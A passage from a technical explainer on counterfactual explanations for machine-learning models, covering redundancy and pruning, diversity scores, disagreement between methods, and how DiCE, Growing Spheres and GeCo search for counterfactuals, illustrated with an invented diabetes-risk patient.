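The formula given by Pawelczyk and colleagues restores only one value in each test, and Redelmeier and colleagues say explicitly that the changes are reversed individually, not simultaneously. But Pawelczyk and colleagues also say that they flip the values back "successively", which could be read as leaving each successfully restored value in place before testing the next. That procedure would give C a redundancy of 1. A footnote in *CARLA* adds that the measure does not consider all possible subsets of changes.

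The test gives meaningless results if it restores one-hot columns one at a time. For example, if it restores "current smoker" to 1 and leaves "former smoker" at 1, the model scores someone who is both. The program has to restore all the columns for a category together.

### When no subset is enough

A stricter requirement is that the counterfactual be irreducible, meaning that no smaller subset of its changes would produce the desired prediction. *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values* (Meulemeester, Mazzine Barbosa De Oliveira and Martens, 2023) includes this requirement in its definition of a counterfactual. A, B and D are irreducible, but C is not, because changing glucose and pressure is enough without changing BMI.

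An irreducible explanation need not be the shortest one available. *Declarative Approaches to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification* (2020) separates two meanings of "minimal". A counterfactual can be minimal because none of its changes can be dropped, or because no other counterfactual has fewer changes. For example, taking only the glucose of 5.2 from the nearest low-risk patient gives 0.76, which is low risk. Taking only that patient's BMI of 24 and pressure of 118 gives 0.66, which is also low risk, and neither change is enough alone. Both explanations are irreducible, but the second needs two changes and the first needs only one.

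*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) also requires irreducibility, and adds a list of the inputs that must keep their present values for the prediction to hold. Inputs that are neither changed nor listed may vary freely. For A, the list contains both BMI and pressure, so A relies on all three inputs although it changes only one. One more point of BMI, for example, would raise the score from 0.92 to 1.02.

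Redundancy cannot replace this requirement, because it can also be too low. Suppose the invented model also adds 0.5 to the score whenever a record lists a diabetes diagnosis without a diabetes drug, or a drug without a diagnosis. The patient has both, so the score is still 1.8. A counterfactual lowers glucose to 5.4 and removes the diagnosis and the drug, for a score of 0.92. Restoring only the diagnosis or only the drug creates a mismatch and raises the score to 1.42, and restoring only glucose raises it to 1.8. Redundancy is therefore 0, but restoring the diagnosis and the drug together leaves the score at 0.92, so two of the three changes were unnecessary.

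Testing every subset of the changes shows whether all of them are needed, but the number of subsets roughly doubles with each added change. Three changes have six smaller subsets to test and ten have 1,022, which is still quick for most models that use tabular data. The test is harder for images. In *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual* (2020), researchers checked 100 explanations from SEDC, a program that looks for image segments whose removal changes the predicted class. They found a smaller explanation in two cases and none in 96. The other two checks took more than 15 seconds because the explanations had 16 and 23 segments, giving 65,518 and 8,388,583 subsets to test. The researchers concluded that the check could be optional.

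That conclusion fits SEDC, which adds one segment at a time to an explanation and stops when the class changes, so it rarely includes unnecessary segments. It doesn't apply to a random search that changes many inputs at once.

### Pruning, and why the order matters

A program can remove unnecessary changes after the search has finished. *Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations* (2023) gives a procedure called Shrink:

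1. Start with a set of changes that produces the desired prediction.
2. Pick one change and undo it, keeping the others.
3. Ask the model for a prediction.
4. If the desired prediction holds, leave that change out for good. Otherwise, put it back.
5. Repeat with the next change until each has had one test.

This procedure differs from the redundancy test in step 4, where each removal is permanent and affects every later test. For C, suppose the order is BMI, pressure, glucose. Undoing the BMI change gives 0.8, so it is removed. Undoing the pressure change as well gives 1.0, and undoing the glucose change instead gives 1.6, so both of those stay. The explanation is now "glucose 5.5 and pressure 130". If pressure comes first, the result is "glucose 5.5 and BMI 27". The order of the loop alone determines whether the patient would need to lower their blood pressure or lose about 12 kg.

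The order in which a program tests whether changes can be removed can also affect how many remain. Starting from the nearest low-risk patient, a program that tests blood pressure, then BMI, then glucose keeps only the glucose change. A program that tests glucose first keeps the BMI and blood pressure changes, because the prediction stays low-risk without the glucose change only if both of the others remain.

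The earliest tests remove the most changes, so a program should first test the changes that are best avoided. If weight loss is the hardest change for this patient, the program should test BMI first. It could instead start with the change that contributes least. Meulemeester and colleagues calculate these contributions by applying SHAP's averaging to the changes in a counterfactual. C lowers the score by 1.4 in total, with glucose contributing 57%, BMI 29% and blood pressure 14%. Pruning blood pressure first leaves a score of 0.6, whereas pruning BMI first leaves 0.8.

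The same researchers show why the contribution of each change can depend on order. In their example, a credit model gives an applicant a score of 0.2, below the approval threshold of 0.5. Raising the salary first has more effect than raising the age first, but it is not enough for approval. Raising the age as well takes the score to 0.95, and the age change has that much effect only after the salary has changed.

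*Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations* also describes a way to avoid the problem of order. Its search may only replace abnormal values with normal ones, and it looks for every irreducible set of changes. When a set fails, a second procedure, Grow, adds changes for as long as the set still fails. The search can then skip every selection within that larger set. If the normal values came from the nearest low-risk patient, the search would find two explanations for the invented patient, glucose alone and BMI with pressure, and the doctor could choose between them.

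Skipping selections in this way assumes that if a set of changes fails, any subset of it fails too. That assumption is false for the model with the diagnosis and the drug. Shrink also fails on that model, because it would test the three changes one by one and remove none.

### The pruning step in DiCE

DiCE has its own version of pruning, which resets slightly changed values after the search. Mothilal and colleagues handle sparsity in this step rather than in the function the search minimises, because the number of changes moves in whole-number jumps, which gradient methods work poorly with.

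The step covers only numerical inputs, not categorical ones. The limit for a slight change is the smaller of the input's MAD and the 10th percentile of patients' distances from the median, where the percentile excludes patients exactly at the median. The 10th percentile is usually much smaller. Suppose it is 0.1 for glucose, 0.6 for BMI and 2 for blood pressure. C changes them by 1.0, 4 and 10, so the step would leave C as it is, and its redundancy would stay at 2. The step removes only slight changes, so larger unnecessary ones can remain.

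The program goes through the inputs in a fixed order, starting with the one that has the largest limit, according to InterpretML's *Source code for dice_ml.explainer_interfaces.explainer_base*. Each limit is in its input's own units, so the order can depend on which units are used. With the figures above, the order would be pressure, BMI, glucose. If a hospital recorded glucose in mg/dL, the glucose limit would be about 1.8, and glucose would move ahead of BMI.

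By default, the program moves each value towards the original in the smallest possible steps and stops when the next step would lose the desired prediction. A value may therefore stop short of the original, in which case the input still counts as changed. The alternative, a binary search, tries the full original value first and then halves the remaining gap. The documentation recommends it only for inputs that have a wide range and affect the prediction in one direction.

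The copy of the code on GitHub titled *explainer base* drops the decimals from the counterfactual's value before measuring the difference. If the patient's glucose is 6.5 and the counterfactual has 6.4, the program subtracts 6 from 6.5 and gets 0.5 instead of 0.1. That exceeds the limit, so a trivial change stays in the explanation. Researchers who use this version on laboratory values such as glucose or potassium should run their own pruning afterwards.

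Mothilal and colleagues found that the step brought numerical values closer to the originals and raised sparsity on all four of their datasets. The counterfactuals in a set then differed from one another in fewer inputs.

### Inputs that move together

Redelmeier and colleagues consider redundancy the least important of the measures they review. They object that it ignores dependence between inputs, so a redundancy of 1 may be misleading when two of the changed inputs are linked.

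Weight loss normally lowers blood pressure. Suppose that lowering this patient's BMI from 31 to 27 would bring their blood pressure down from 140 to about 130. The blood pressure change in C would then result from the BMI change and require no extra effort from the patient. The redundancy test undoes the blood pressure change alone, which produces a record of someone who has lost 12 kg with no effect on their blood pressure. The model will score that record, but few such patients exist.

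Pruning can do more harm when the linked change is what makes the record possible. Mothilal and colleagues found that, among counterfactuals for an income model, more than a third of those that changed education were infeasible, mostly because they added a degree without making the person older. A counterfactual that raised both education and age would avoid this. But if the model's prediction did not depend on the extra years, the redundancy test would mark the age change as unnecessary, and pruning it would make the record impossible.

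The argument for keeping the redundancy measure is that many programs treat inputs as independent. Pawelczyk and colleagues call redundancy particularly important for such methods. A random search that draws a new value for every input doesn't use the relationship between weight and blood pressure, so if it changes both, that is a coincidence. In Pawelczyk and colleagues' benchmark, such a search left nearly four unnecessary changes per counterfactual on census data, compared with about half a change for DiCE. Physiology doesn't explain a gap of that size, because both programs ignore dependence between inputs.

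Restoring linked inputs together answers much of the objection. If BMI and blood pressure form one group, the test on C has two steps. Restoring glucose gives a score of 1.2, and restoring BMI and blood pressure together gives 1.0. Both scores are high risk, so redundancy falls from 2 to 0. Someone has to choose the groups, though a clinician could probably do so quickly for common measurements. Without groups, redundancy is a fair way to compare search programs but a poor guide to which changes to delete from a patient's explanation.

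### What the spare changes were doing

Unnecessary changes can keep a counterfactual valid when the model or the patient's inputs change. In the earlier example, A became invalid after the model was retrained, while C stayed valid. The table adds the two pruned versions of C and a larger shift in the BMI weight, to 0.14. The last column shows the glucose level below which the original model still classifies the patient as low risk.

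| Counterfactual | Original score | BMI weight 0.12 | BMI weight 0.14 | Glucose must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 6.25 |
| C without the pressure change | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 6.00 |
| C without the BMI change | 0.80 | 0.92 | **1.04** | 5.75 |
| A | 0.92 | **1.04** | **1.16** | 5.50 |

Bold scores are high risk. C remains valid under both shifts. Both pruned versions remain valid under the smaller shift, but the one without the BMI change fails under the larger one. Each change that pruning removes also leaves the patient less room for error on glucose. Virgolin and Fracaros prove the limiting case of this pattern, in which the smallest counterfactual fails under any setback.

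*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) notes that many of the usual criteria conflict, and suggests that people could make the trade-off themselves or decide that one criterion matters most. A simple compromise for pruning is to require a margin in step 4 of Shrink. If the score has to stay below 0.7 instead of 1.0, the pressure change in C can still be removed, because the score is then 0.6, but the BMI change has to stay.

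DiCE similarly lets users set the probability threshold (0.5 by default) at which its pruning stops. For a patient who should move to low risk, a user can set it to 0.3, and pruning will then stop before the predicted risk rises above 30%.

Redundancy depends on the margin in the same way. C has a redundancy of 2 when the score must stay below 1.0, 1 when it must stay below 0.7, and 0 when it must stay below 0.5. A program that aims for a wide margin will appear to make unnecessary changes if the evaluation tests its output at the threshold with no margin, so a redundancy score should be reported with the threshold used.

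### Redundant changes and duplicate alternatives

Some papers also use "redundant" for nearly identical counterfactuals in one set, which is a separate problem. "Glucose 5.4" and "glucose 5.3" are both irreducible and have no redundant changes, but together they give the patient effectively only one option. C, by contrast, has redundant changes even when it is the only counterfactual offered.

Pruning unnecessary changes can make two different counterfactuals identical. Suppose a search returns a record with glucose 5.4 and pressure 138, and another with glucose 5.4 and BMI 30. They score 0.88 and 0.82, and each contains one unnecessary change. Pruning removes the pressure change from the first and the BMI change from the second, so both become counterfactual A.

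## Do the alternatives offered differ from one another?

A doctor may know that one of the changes in a counterfactual is unsuitable for a patient. Suppose the invented patient has had dangerous falls in blood sugar, so the doctor does not want to lower glucose further. Counterfactuals A, B and C all lower glucose, which leaves only D. For another patient with the same readings, a drug to lower blood pressure may be contraindicated, and A or B would be better. The search program usually has no information about either problem, so offering several options improves the chance that one is usable.

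Wachter and colleagues suggested early on that a range of "close possible worlds" may help more than the single closest one. People also differ in which changes they find hard. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a user study in which participants chose between the counterfactual closest in plain distance and the one closest under their own weights for each input. On average, they chose the second 80.2% of the time. The study didn't test lists of options, but it suggests that no single "closest" record will suit everyone.

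A list helps only if its entries differ, so duplicate alternatives such as "glucose 5.4" and "glucose 5.3" add nothing to it.

### Scoring a set

The simplest diversity score is the mean pairwise distance, which is the average distance between all pairs of counterfactuals in the set. With the MAD distance from the first section, A and B are 2.9 apart, A and C 2.5, and B and C 2.3, so the set scores 2.6.

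Mothilal and colleagues also use a count-based score, the share of inputs whose values differ between two counterfactuals, averaged over all pairs. A and B have the same blood pressure, so two of their three values differ. A and C differ in all three values, as do B and C. The score is therefore 0.89.

For its search, DiCE uses a determinant instead. It builds a table *K* with one row and one column per counterfactual, where each entry measures how similar two of them are:

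$$K_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+d(c_i,c_j)}, \qquad \text{diversity} = \det(K)$$

Identical counterfactuals have a similarity of 1, and the similarity approaches 0 as the distance grows. For two counterfactuals at distance *d*, the determinant is

$$1 - \frac{1}{(1+d)^2}$$

The score is 0 for exact duplicates and 0.75 at a distance of 1, and it approaches 1 as the distance increases. "Glucose 5.4" and "glucose 5.3" have a distance of 0.2 and score 0.31.

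The determinant detects duplicates that the mean pairwise distance can miss. A list containing A twice and D once has pairwise distances of 0, 6.2 and 6.2, with a mean of 4.1. The list A, B, D has the same mean because B's values all lie between A's and D's. The determinant is 0 for the list with the duplicate and 0.88 for the other.

### Different values, same course of action

All three scores compare the counterfactuals only with one another, not with the patient's original record, so they can be high even when every option includes the same change. A, B and C have a count-based score of 0.89 although all three lower glucose. Replacing C with D gives the patient an option that does not change glucose, but the score is still 0.89.

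A score based on which inputs change can distinguish these lists. For each pair of counterfactuals, the score is the number of inputs that only one of them changes, divided by the number that at least one changes. A changes glucose and B changes glucose and BMI, so they score 1/2. A and D change no inputs in common, so they score 1. An even simpler check is to count the inputs that at least one option leaves at their original values.

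| Score | A, B, C | A, B, D |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Determinant | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Share of values that differ | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Difference in which inputs change | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Inputs that some option leaves alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The last row is probably the most useful to a clinician, since it shows whether any alternative remains when a given input can't be changed. For the list A, B, C, none remains if that input is glucose. The last two scores don't account for direction, so raising and lowering the dose of the same drug would count as the same change unless the program treats them as separate.

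Published sets of counterfactuals can also be redundant. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (Asael, Deutch and colleagues, 2026) gives three ways for a model to value a 679-square-foot Manhattan flat at over $1 million. The set's determinant, a measure of diversity, is 0.88, but all three options make the flat at least twice as large. Mothilal and colleagues show four counterfactuals for a rejected loan applicant, all of which change both the applicant's income and the loan grade. The lender assigns the grade, so the applicant cannot fully act on any of the four.

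*Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues, 2023) reviews 33 methods that produce several counterfactuals. Laugel and colleagues classify 24 of them, including DiCE, as aiming for differences in input values, and only six as aiming for differences in the actions required. Some of the others offer different trade-offs between criteria, such as one counterfactual that is very close to the original and another that changes few inputs. Laugel and colleagues argue that diversity serves users only if they can see it, and that a difference in actions is easy to see. They make an exception for developers debugging a model, because counterfactuals with scattered values can show where the decision boundary lies.

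### The cost of being different

The counterfactuals closest to a patient tend to be close to one another, so a more diverse list usually contains larger changes. DiCE handles this conflict by putting both aims into one objective, which its search minimises:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{loss}(f(c_i),y) \;+\; \frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d(c_i,x) \;-\; \lambda_2 \det(K)$$

The first two terms serve the same purposes as in Wachter and colleagues' formula, but are averaged over the *k* counterfactuals in the list. The third rewards diversity. Mothilal and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.5 and λ₂ to 1 after trying a range of values.

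Suppose the program must choose two of the four counterfactuals for the invented patient. All four are valid, so we can leave out the prediction loss. Mothilal and colleagues average the scaled differences over the inputs instead of adding them up, so each distance is a third of the one given above.

| Pair | Average distance from patient | Determinant | Objective, λ₁ = 0.5 | Objective, λ₁ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
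| A and B | 0.81 | 0.74 | −0.33 | **0.07** |
| A and D | 1.03 | 0.89 | **−0.38** | 0.14 |

Bold marks the lower (better) value. None of the other four pairs does better at either setting. At λ₁ = 0.5, the patient gets an option that leaves glucose unchanged, while at λ₁ = 1 both options lower it. The switch happens at about λ₁ = 0.7. Clinicians would have no reason to prefer 0.6 to 0.8, so someone should check how the chosen weights affect real patients' lists.

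Mothilal and colleagues tested the objective on four datasets about income, loans and bail, with 500 cases from each. DiCE's lists were more diverse than those from similar searches without the diversity term, up to eleven times more diverse for the numerical inputs in one loan dataset. DiCE's counterfactuals were also farther from the original records. The searches without the diversity term returned more duplicates as the requested number of counterfactuals rose. On the bail data, which has only five inputs, none of these searches found more than six different valid counterfactuals for any case.

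This limit exists partly because three inputs can change in only seven combinations, so at least two of any eight counterfactuals for the invented patient must change the same inputs. Laugel and colleagues note that most methods let the user ask for any number of options, with no warning that the extra ones may be redundant.

### Why a diversity score needs its scale

Determinants from different studies are not directly comparable, even though they always lie between 0 and 1, because they depend on the distance used, and papers use different ones. Asael and colleagues add up the MAD-scaled differences, and Mothilal and colleagues average them. *GradCFA* (2026) adds up plain absolute differences. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) uses the Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squares) between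 normalised inputs. The table applies these formulas to A and B, using the invented ranges from the first section to scale the inputs for the last two.

| Distance | Between A and B | Determinant |
|---|---|---|
| MAD-scaled, summed | 2.87 | 0.93 |
| MAD-scaled, averaged | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Range-scaled, summed | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Range-scaled, Euclidean | 0.18 | 0.28 |

The same two records can score anywhere from 0.28 to 0.93. Summed distances also grow with the number of inputs, which pushes the determinant towards 1 and makes good lists hard to tell from bad ones. In an example from Asael and colleagues, two flats in Queens that differ by one bedroom and 100 square feet score 0.786, while a small flat in Manhattan and a house in Brooklyn with three times the floor area score 0.983.

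The scale also affects the search. Asael and colleagues give diversity a weight of 2/3 and distance a weight of 1/3. The three options for the Manhattan flat have an average distance of 5.72 and a determinant of 0.88, so distance contributes −1.91 to the overall score and diversity contributes 0.59. Raising the determinant to its maximum would add only 0.08, the same gain as cutting the average distance by 0.24. In practice, distance would almost entirely determine which options the search selects.

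Both scores also depend on how many counterfactuals a program returns. The pair A and D has a mean distance of 6.2 and a determinant of 0.98. Adding B gives the patient one more choice but lowers the mean distance to 4.1 and the determinant to 0.88. A program that returns two counterfactuals can therefore score higher than one that returns the same two plus another.

*Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) also measures diversity between the classes that the counterfactuals receive, rather than between their inputs. This would be pointless for a model that predicts only high or low risk. Diversity scores are informative when one study applies the same formula, scaling and number of options to every program. Between studies, a difference of 0.1 or even 0.5 may mean nothing.

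### Ten programs, one patient

Different methods often give different explanations for the same person. Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, measured this on 40 public datasets. On each, they trained a random forest and a neural network, then explained 200 predictions from each model with ten counterfactual methods, SHAP, and Anchors, which gives a rule under which the prediction holds. This produced 192,000 explanations.

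Different methods can offer very different alternatives for the same person. For a 26-year-old widow whom the model placed in the lower income class, one method changed only her capital gains. Another changed her to a 39-year-old man with a master's degree who had never married and whose relationship was listed as "wife".

Brughmans and colleagues used two main measures. Exclusion is the share of inputs that at least one method leaves out of its explanation, and span is the share that at least one method includes. Both are averages over the 200 people. These are the results for the ten counterfactual methods with the random forests:

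| Data | Inputs | Exclusion | Span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 98.0% | 91.8% |
| Breast cancer (breast_w) | 9 | 99.6% | 87.8% |
| Thyroid disease (hypothyroid) | 25 | 99.9% | 31.6% |
| Average of all 40 datasets | | 99.6% | 62.1% |

For the diabetes data, someone with all ten methods could therefore include or leave out almost any input they chose. The neural networks gave nearly the same averages (99.6% and 63.3%).

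These figures exaggerate how much two typical methods disagree. With ten methods, one short explanation is enough to exclude most inputs, and one of the methods changed only about 15% of inputs on average. One long explanation likewise raises the span, and the genetic search alone changed about 74% of inputs. The datasets are also less varied than they look, because two of them, "diabetes" and "pima", appear to be the same data. They have the same class proportions and the same number of records and inputs.

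The comparisons between pairs of methods are more informative. Brughmans and colleagues ran both a random and a genetic search from the DiCE library. With the random forests, the genetic search left alone 44% of the inputs that the random search changed. The random search left alone 70% of the inputs that the genetic search changed, partly because the genetic search changed so many more. Two versions of a method called NICE, one aiming for a short distance and the other for few changes, largely agreed, with only 17% and 8% of changed inputs missing from the other's explanation. The kind of model hardly mattered, but the choice of search can matter a great deal, even within one library.

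### For and against many explanations

Brughmans and colleagues stress that explanations can disagree and still all be correct, since every valid counterfactual changes the prediction. Disagreement may mean that the decision is too complicated for one explanation to capture. They regard most medical uses as cooperative, because doctor and patient both want the patient to do well. In that setting, having several answers is mostly an advantage because it gives the doctor more to choose from. Laugel and colleagues add evidence that medical students who learned a complex idea through a single analogy were at high risk of misunderstanding it.

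A choice of explanations can be abused when the person choosing has a decision to defend. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) warn in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that explanations which highlight a few inputs give decision makers unchecked power. For example, an insurer that used a risk model to refuse a treatment could pick a counterfactual that doesn't mention the patient's sex or postcode. An auditor would struggle to prove that the choice was deliberate. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* that ordinary variation among valid counterfactuals often exceeds the effect of deliberate selection.

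Showing the patient every explanation would prevent selective choice, but Brughmans and colleagues think it could overwhelm people and reveal too much about a commercial model. Merging several explanations into one only moves the choice to the merging program. They conclude that decision makers' best available option is to document how they produced the explanation and let a third party review it. A hospital could do the simplest version of this now by choosing the program, its settings and the number of options before looking at any patient's results.

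How many options to show is an open question. Mothilal and colleagues tried to estimate the number by using a simple program in place of a human reader. The program is given the original record and the counterfactuals, and it assigns any new record the prediction of the nearest one. Its performance improved so quickly as counterfactuals were added that two might be enough for it to approximate the model's behaviour around that person reasonably well. The test involved no people, and a doctor's search for a workable treatment is a different task from guessing a model's predictions.

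### From many candidates to a short list

Running several programs can produce dozens of candidates. One way to reduce the number is to keep only the Pareto set, the candidates that no other candidate dominates. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one.

Stępka, Lango and Stefanowski (2024), in *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals*, applied dominance filtering to the combined output of nine methods. For one person in census data, the methods returned 82 candidates. Removing the invalid ones left 77, removing those that changed race, sex or native country left 59, and removing dominated candidates left 13. The procedure then selected the candidate closest to an ideal point, which combined the best value found on each criterion. On average across four datasets, the dominance step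 removed 83% of the candidates left by the earlier filters.

The selected counterfactuals had the best average rank across seven measures on every dataset. This is partly a result of the selection procedure, which removed every candidate that failed one of the measures, actionability, and then chose among the rest using three others. None of the four datasets was medical, and nobody asked users whether they preferred the selected explanation.

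The procedure also has no criterion for diversity. DiCE supplied 20 valid and actionable candidates per person, but on every dataset fewer than three, on average, remained after the dominance step. Diverse candidates tend to lie farther from the original, so selecting for closeness is likely to discard many of them.

The invented patient shows how much depends on the criteria. Judged on distance and number of changes, A beats B, C and D on both, so dominance leaves only A and removes the one option that spares glucose. Now add the margin by which each score clears the threshold:

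| Counterfactual | Distance | Inputs changed | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2 | 1 | 0.08 |
| B | 2.7 | 2 | 0.10 |
| C | 4.3 | 3 | 0.60 |
| D | 4.0 | 2 | 0.20 |

With three criteria, no candidate dominates another, so all four remain. The ideal candidate would have a distance of 2.2, one change and a margin of 0.60. When each criterion is scaled from 0 to 1, A is nearest to this ideal if the program adds up the shortfalls on the three criteria, and D is nearest if it counts only the largest shortfall. Stępka and colleagues tested both rules, along with the Euclidean distance, and found that the average quality scores differed little. For this patient, though, the two rules lead to entirely different treatment goals.

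*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* reports that, apart from validity, there are no clear guidelines on which measure to use, and that papers introducing a new method generally show that it does better on measures they selected. It recommends combining several good methods, filtering the results by dominance, and letting the user look at all the remaining counterfactuals if there are only a few. It reserves the ideal-candidate step for longer lists.

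It would be safer for a clinician to group the candidates by which inputs they change, then apply dominance only within each group. A plan with a larger change in glucose would still lose to one with a smaller change, but neither could eliminate a plan based on weight and blood pressure. *DCFO* (2025), a method for explaining why a program has flagged a record as an outlier, does something similar, accepting a new counterfactual only if it comes from a region of the data that has not already supplied one. In the invented case, each of the four counterfactuals is alone in its group, so all four survive. If the doctor wants only two, A and D are the only pair with no changed input in common.

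## How do random, genetic and other searches find counterfactuals?

A short list of counterfactuals can include only records that a search program has found. The number of possible records is enormous, and few are both valid and close to the patient's own. Programs differ in where they start, how they move from one candidate to the next, and what information they need. Some use only the model's predictions, some also use other patients' records, and some need access to the model's internals.

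### Random search

The simplest approach is to change inputs at random and keep whatever alters the prediction. The code for the random method in DiCE does this as follows:

1. Make 1,000 copies of the patient's record.
2. For each copy, draw a spare random value for every input that may vary. Numerical values can come from anywhere in the permitted range, which by default is the range in the training data.
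3. In each copy, pick one input at random and replace its value with the spare one.
4. Score all the copies and add the valid ones to a pool, leaving out duplicates.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 on the same copies, so that changes accumulate. Stop after at least two rounds, once the pool is large enough.
6. Return a random selection from the pool.

The search therefore tries one change per copy, then up to two, and so on. It needs at least 2,000 predictions per patient but no knowledge of how the model works.

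Steps 5 and 6 undo much of the sparsity benefit of starting with one change. A copy that is already valid after one change still gets a second, and the final selection does not favour records with fewer or smaller changes. Suppose the invented population has glucose values from 4 to 14, BMI from 18 to 48 and blood pressure from 90 to 190, with BMI and pressure in whole numbers. A single change is enough only if glucose falls below 5.5, BMI below 23 or pressure below 100. Only 30 values qualify, so the first round adds about 30 different records to the pool. The second adds about 100 records with two changes, and about 80 of those include a change that was not needed for validity. If the program returns four records, an average of three will have two changed inputs.

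Drawing values evenly from the whole range also produces odd patients. DiCE's *Generating counterfactual explanations with any ML model*, a tutorial that uses income data, looks for changes that would give a 27-year-old blue-collar worker a high predicted income. In one random run, all four counterfactuals gave the worker an associate degree and an age between 61 and 87. According to the tutorial, random sampling gives less sparse counterfactuals, and the problem grows as more are requested. In another run, one of the four records still had the original prediction. A tie would explain this, because the search accepts a probability of exactly 0.5 as valid but the labelling step assigns it to the low-income class.

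Two DiCE settings can cause problems for clinics with low risk thresholds. By default, DiCE searches for the opposite of the class that the model's software assigns, so if a patient's risk lies between the clinic's threshold and the software's, the user has to request the low-risk class explicitly. When the user asks what would make a low-risk patient high risk, the code replaces any threshold below 0.5 with 0.75. For a clinic that acts at 10%, the counterfactuals would then describe patients with far higher predicted risk than the clinic's definition requires.

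### Growing Spheres

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, consider a physician who does not know how a diagnostic model works or which patients it was trained on. Their method, Growing Spheres, uses no patient data except the record it explains, but it assumes that all inputs are already on a common scale.

The program generates thousands of random points in a small ball around the patient's record (10,000 in one experiment). If any of them receives the other prediction, the ball may extend past the nearest decision boundary, so the program halves the radius until none does. It then generates points in shells, each farther out than the last, until one receives the other prediction. The published pseudocode skips the first shell outside the ball. This is probably a mistake, and it could matter because after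 a halving the nearest counterfactual is likely to be in that shell.

A second stage shortens the explanation. The program restores the input with the smallest change to its original value, checks the prediction, and continues with the next smallest until the prediction reverts. It then returns the last record that was still valid.

For the invented patient, with inputs scaled by their MADs, the first stage might return a glucose of 5.9, a BMI of 28.4 and a blood pressure of 134. This point scores 0.94. Blood pressure has changed least, but restoring it raises the score to 1.06, so the second stage stops at once and all three changes remain. The closer the first stage's point is to the patient, the fewer changes the second stage can undo. The changes it does undo are mostly to inputs that the model hardly uses.

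Random directions also become inefficient as inputs are added. For a roughly linear model with 55 inputs, the best of 10,000 random directions would reach the decision boundary at about twice the shortest distance. Laugel and colleagues accept that the generated records may be absurd, because they want to explain the classifier whether or not it matches reality. Such records are reasonable for testing a model, but a doctor would need to check each one before discussing it with a patient.

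### Genetic search

A genetic search keeps a population of candidates and improves it over several generations. A fitness score ranks the candidates, and selection discards the worst. Crossover builds a new candidate from the values of two survivors, and mutation changes some values at random.

*GeCo* adapts genetic search to counterfactuals by starting from the patient and adding changes gradually. Each record in its starting population has only one changed input. For each input, GeCo samples 20 values from those that occur in the data, favouring common ones. It keeps the 100 fittest candidates, and in each generation mutation changes one more input in every candidate. Crossover is less random than usual because GeCo groups the candidates by which inputs they change, takes the fittest from each group and combines them in pairs.

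The fitness score is the distance from the original record, plus a penalty of at least 1 if the candidate is not valid. GeCo's distance never exceeds 1, so every valid candidate ranks ahead of every invalid one. The search stops when the five fittest candidates are all valid and none of them is new.

Users can also write rules, for example that age can only rise, or that a higher degree requires age to rise by more than four years. When a candidate breaks the second rule, GeCo raises the age. Users can group inputs so that GeCo takes their values together from one real record. Grouping BMI with blood pressure would prevent the unlikely combinations that arise when a search changes them independently.

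### One generation by hand

This small example applies GeCo's rules to the invented patient, with two starting values per input and three survivors. The distance is the average of the share of inputs changed and the Gower distance. A high-risk candidate also gets a penalty of 1 plus the amount by which its score exceeds 1.0. Lower fitness is better, and survivors are in bold.

| Starting population | Score | Fitness |
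|---|---|---|
| **Glucose 5.7** | 1.16 | 1.340 |
| Glucose 6.1 | 1.48 | 1.653 |
| **BMI 27** | 1.40 | 1.589 |
| BMI 29 | 1.60 | 1.778 |
| **Pressure 120** | 1.40 | 1.600 |
| Pressure 132 | 1.64 | 1.820 |

None of these candidates is valid, but the penalty is still smallest for those closest to the threshold. Crossover then combines the three survivors in pairs, and two mutations each add a random change to one survivor.

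| New candidate | Source | Score | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Glucose 5.7, BMI 27** | Crossover | 0.76 | 0.369 |
| **Glucose 5.7, pressure 120** | Crossover | 0.76 | 0.380 |
| BMI 27, pressure 120 | Crossover | 1.00 | 1.389 |
| **Glucose 5.9, BMI 27** | Mutation | 0.92 | 0.366 |
| Glucose 5.7, BMI 34 | Mutation | 1.46 | 1.823 |

After one generation all three survivors are valid, but this run can no longer reach counterfactual A, which lowers only glucose, to 5.4, and would have a fitness of 0.185. Crossover and mutation never reduce the number of changed inputs, so a record with one change can only come from the starting population. With 20 starting values per input, GeCo would very probably draw a glucose value below 5.5, though it might be 4.9 instead of 5.4. An optional version of mutation replaces values that have already changed with ones nearer the original.

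The search is thorough, but it runs the model on tens of thousands of candidates, which could be expensive for a hospital that pays for each query to a supplier's model. The researchers made GeCo up to five times faster, partly by simplifying the model's code for the inputs that stay fixed. That simplification requires access to the code, but the search itself does not.

### The genetic method in DiCE

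A note in the source code describes the genetic method in DiCE as similar to GeCo. Unlike GeCo, it starts with the nearest training records that the model already places in the desired class, adding random valid records if there are too few. The population is ten times the number of counterfactuals requested. The loss is the sum of three terms: how far the prediction falls short, the distance, and the share of inputs changed, with the last two each weighted 0.2. The search ends when the best loss has barely moved for five generations and the leading candidates are valid, or after 500 generations.

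The published code departs from this design in several ways:

- Mutation should give a numerical input a random value, but the code uses the bottom of the range as both the lower and the upper limit. A mutated glucose in the invented population is therefore always 4.0.
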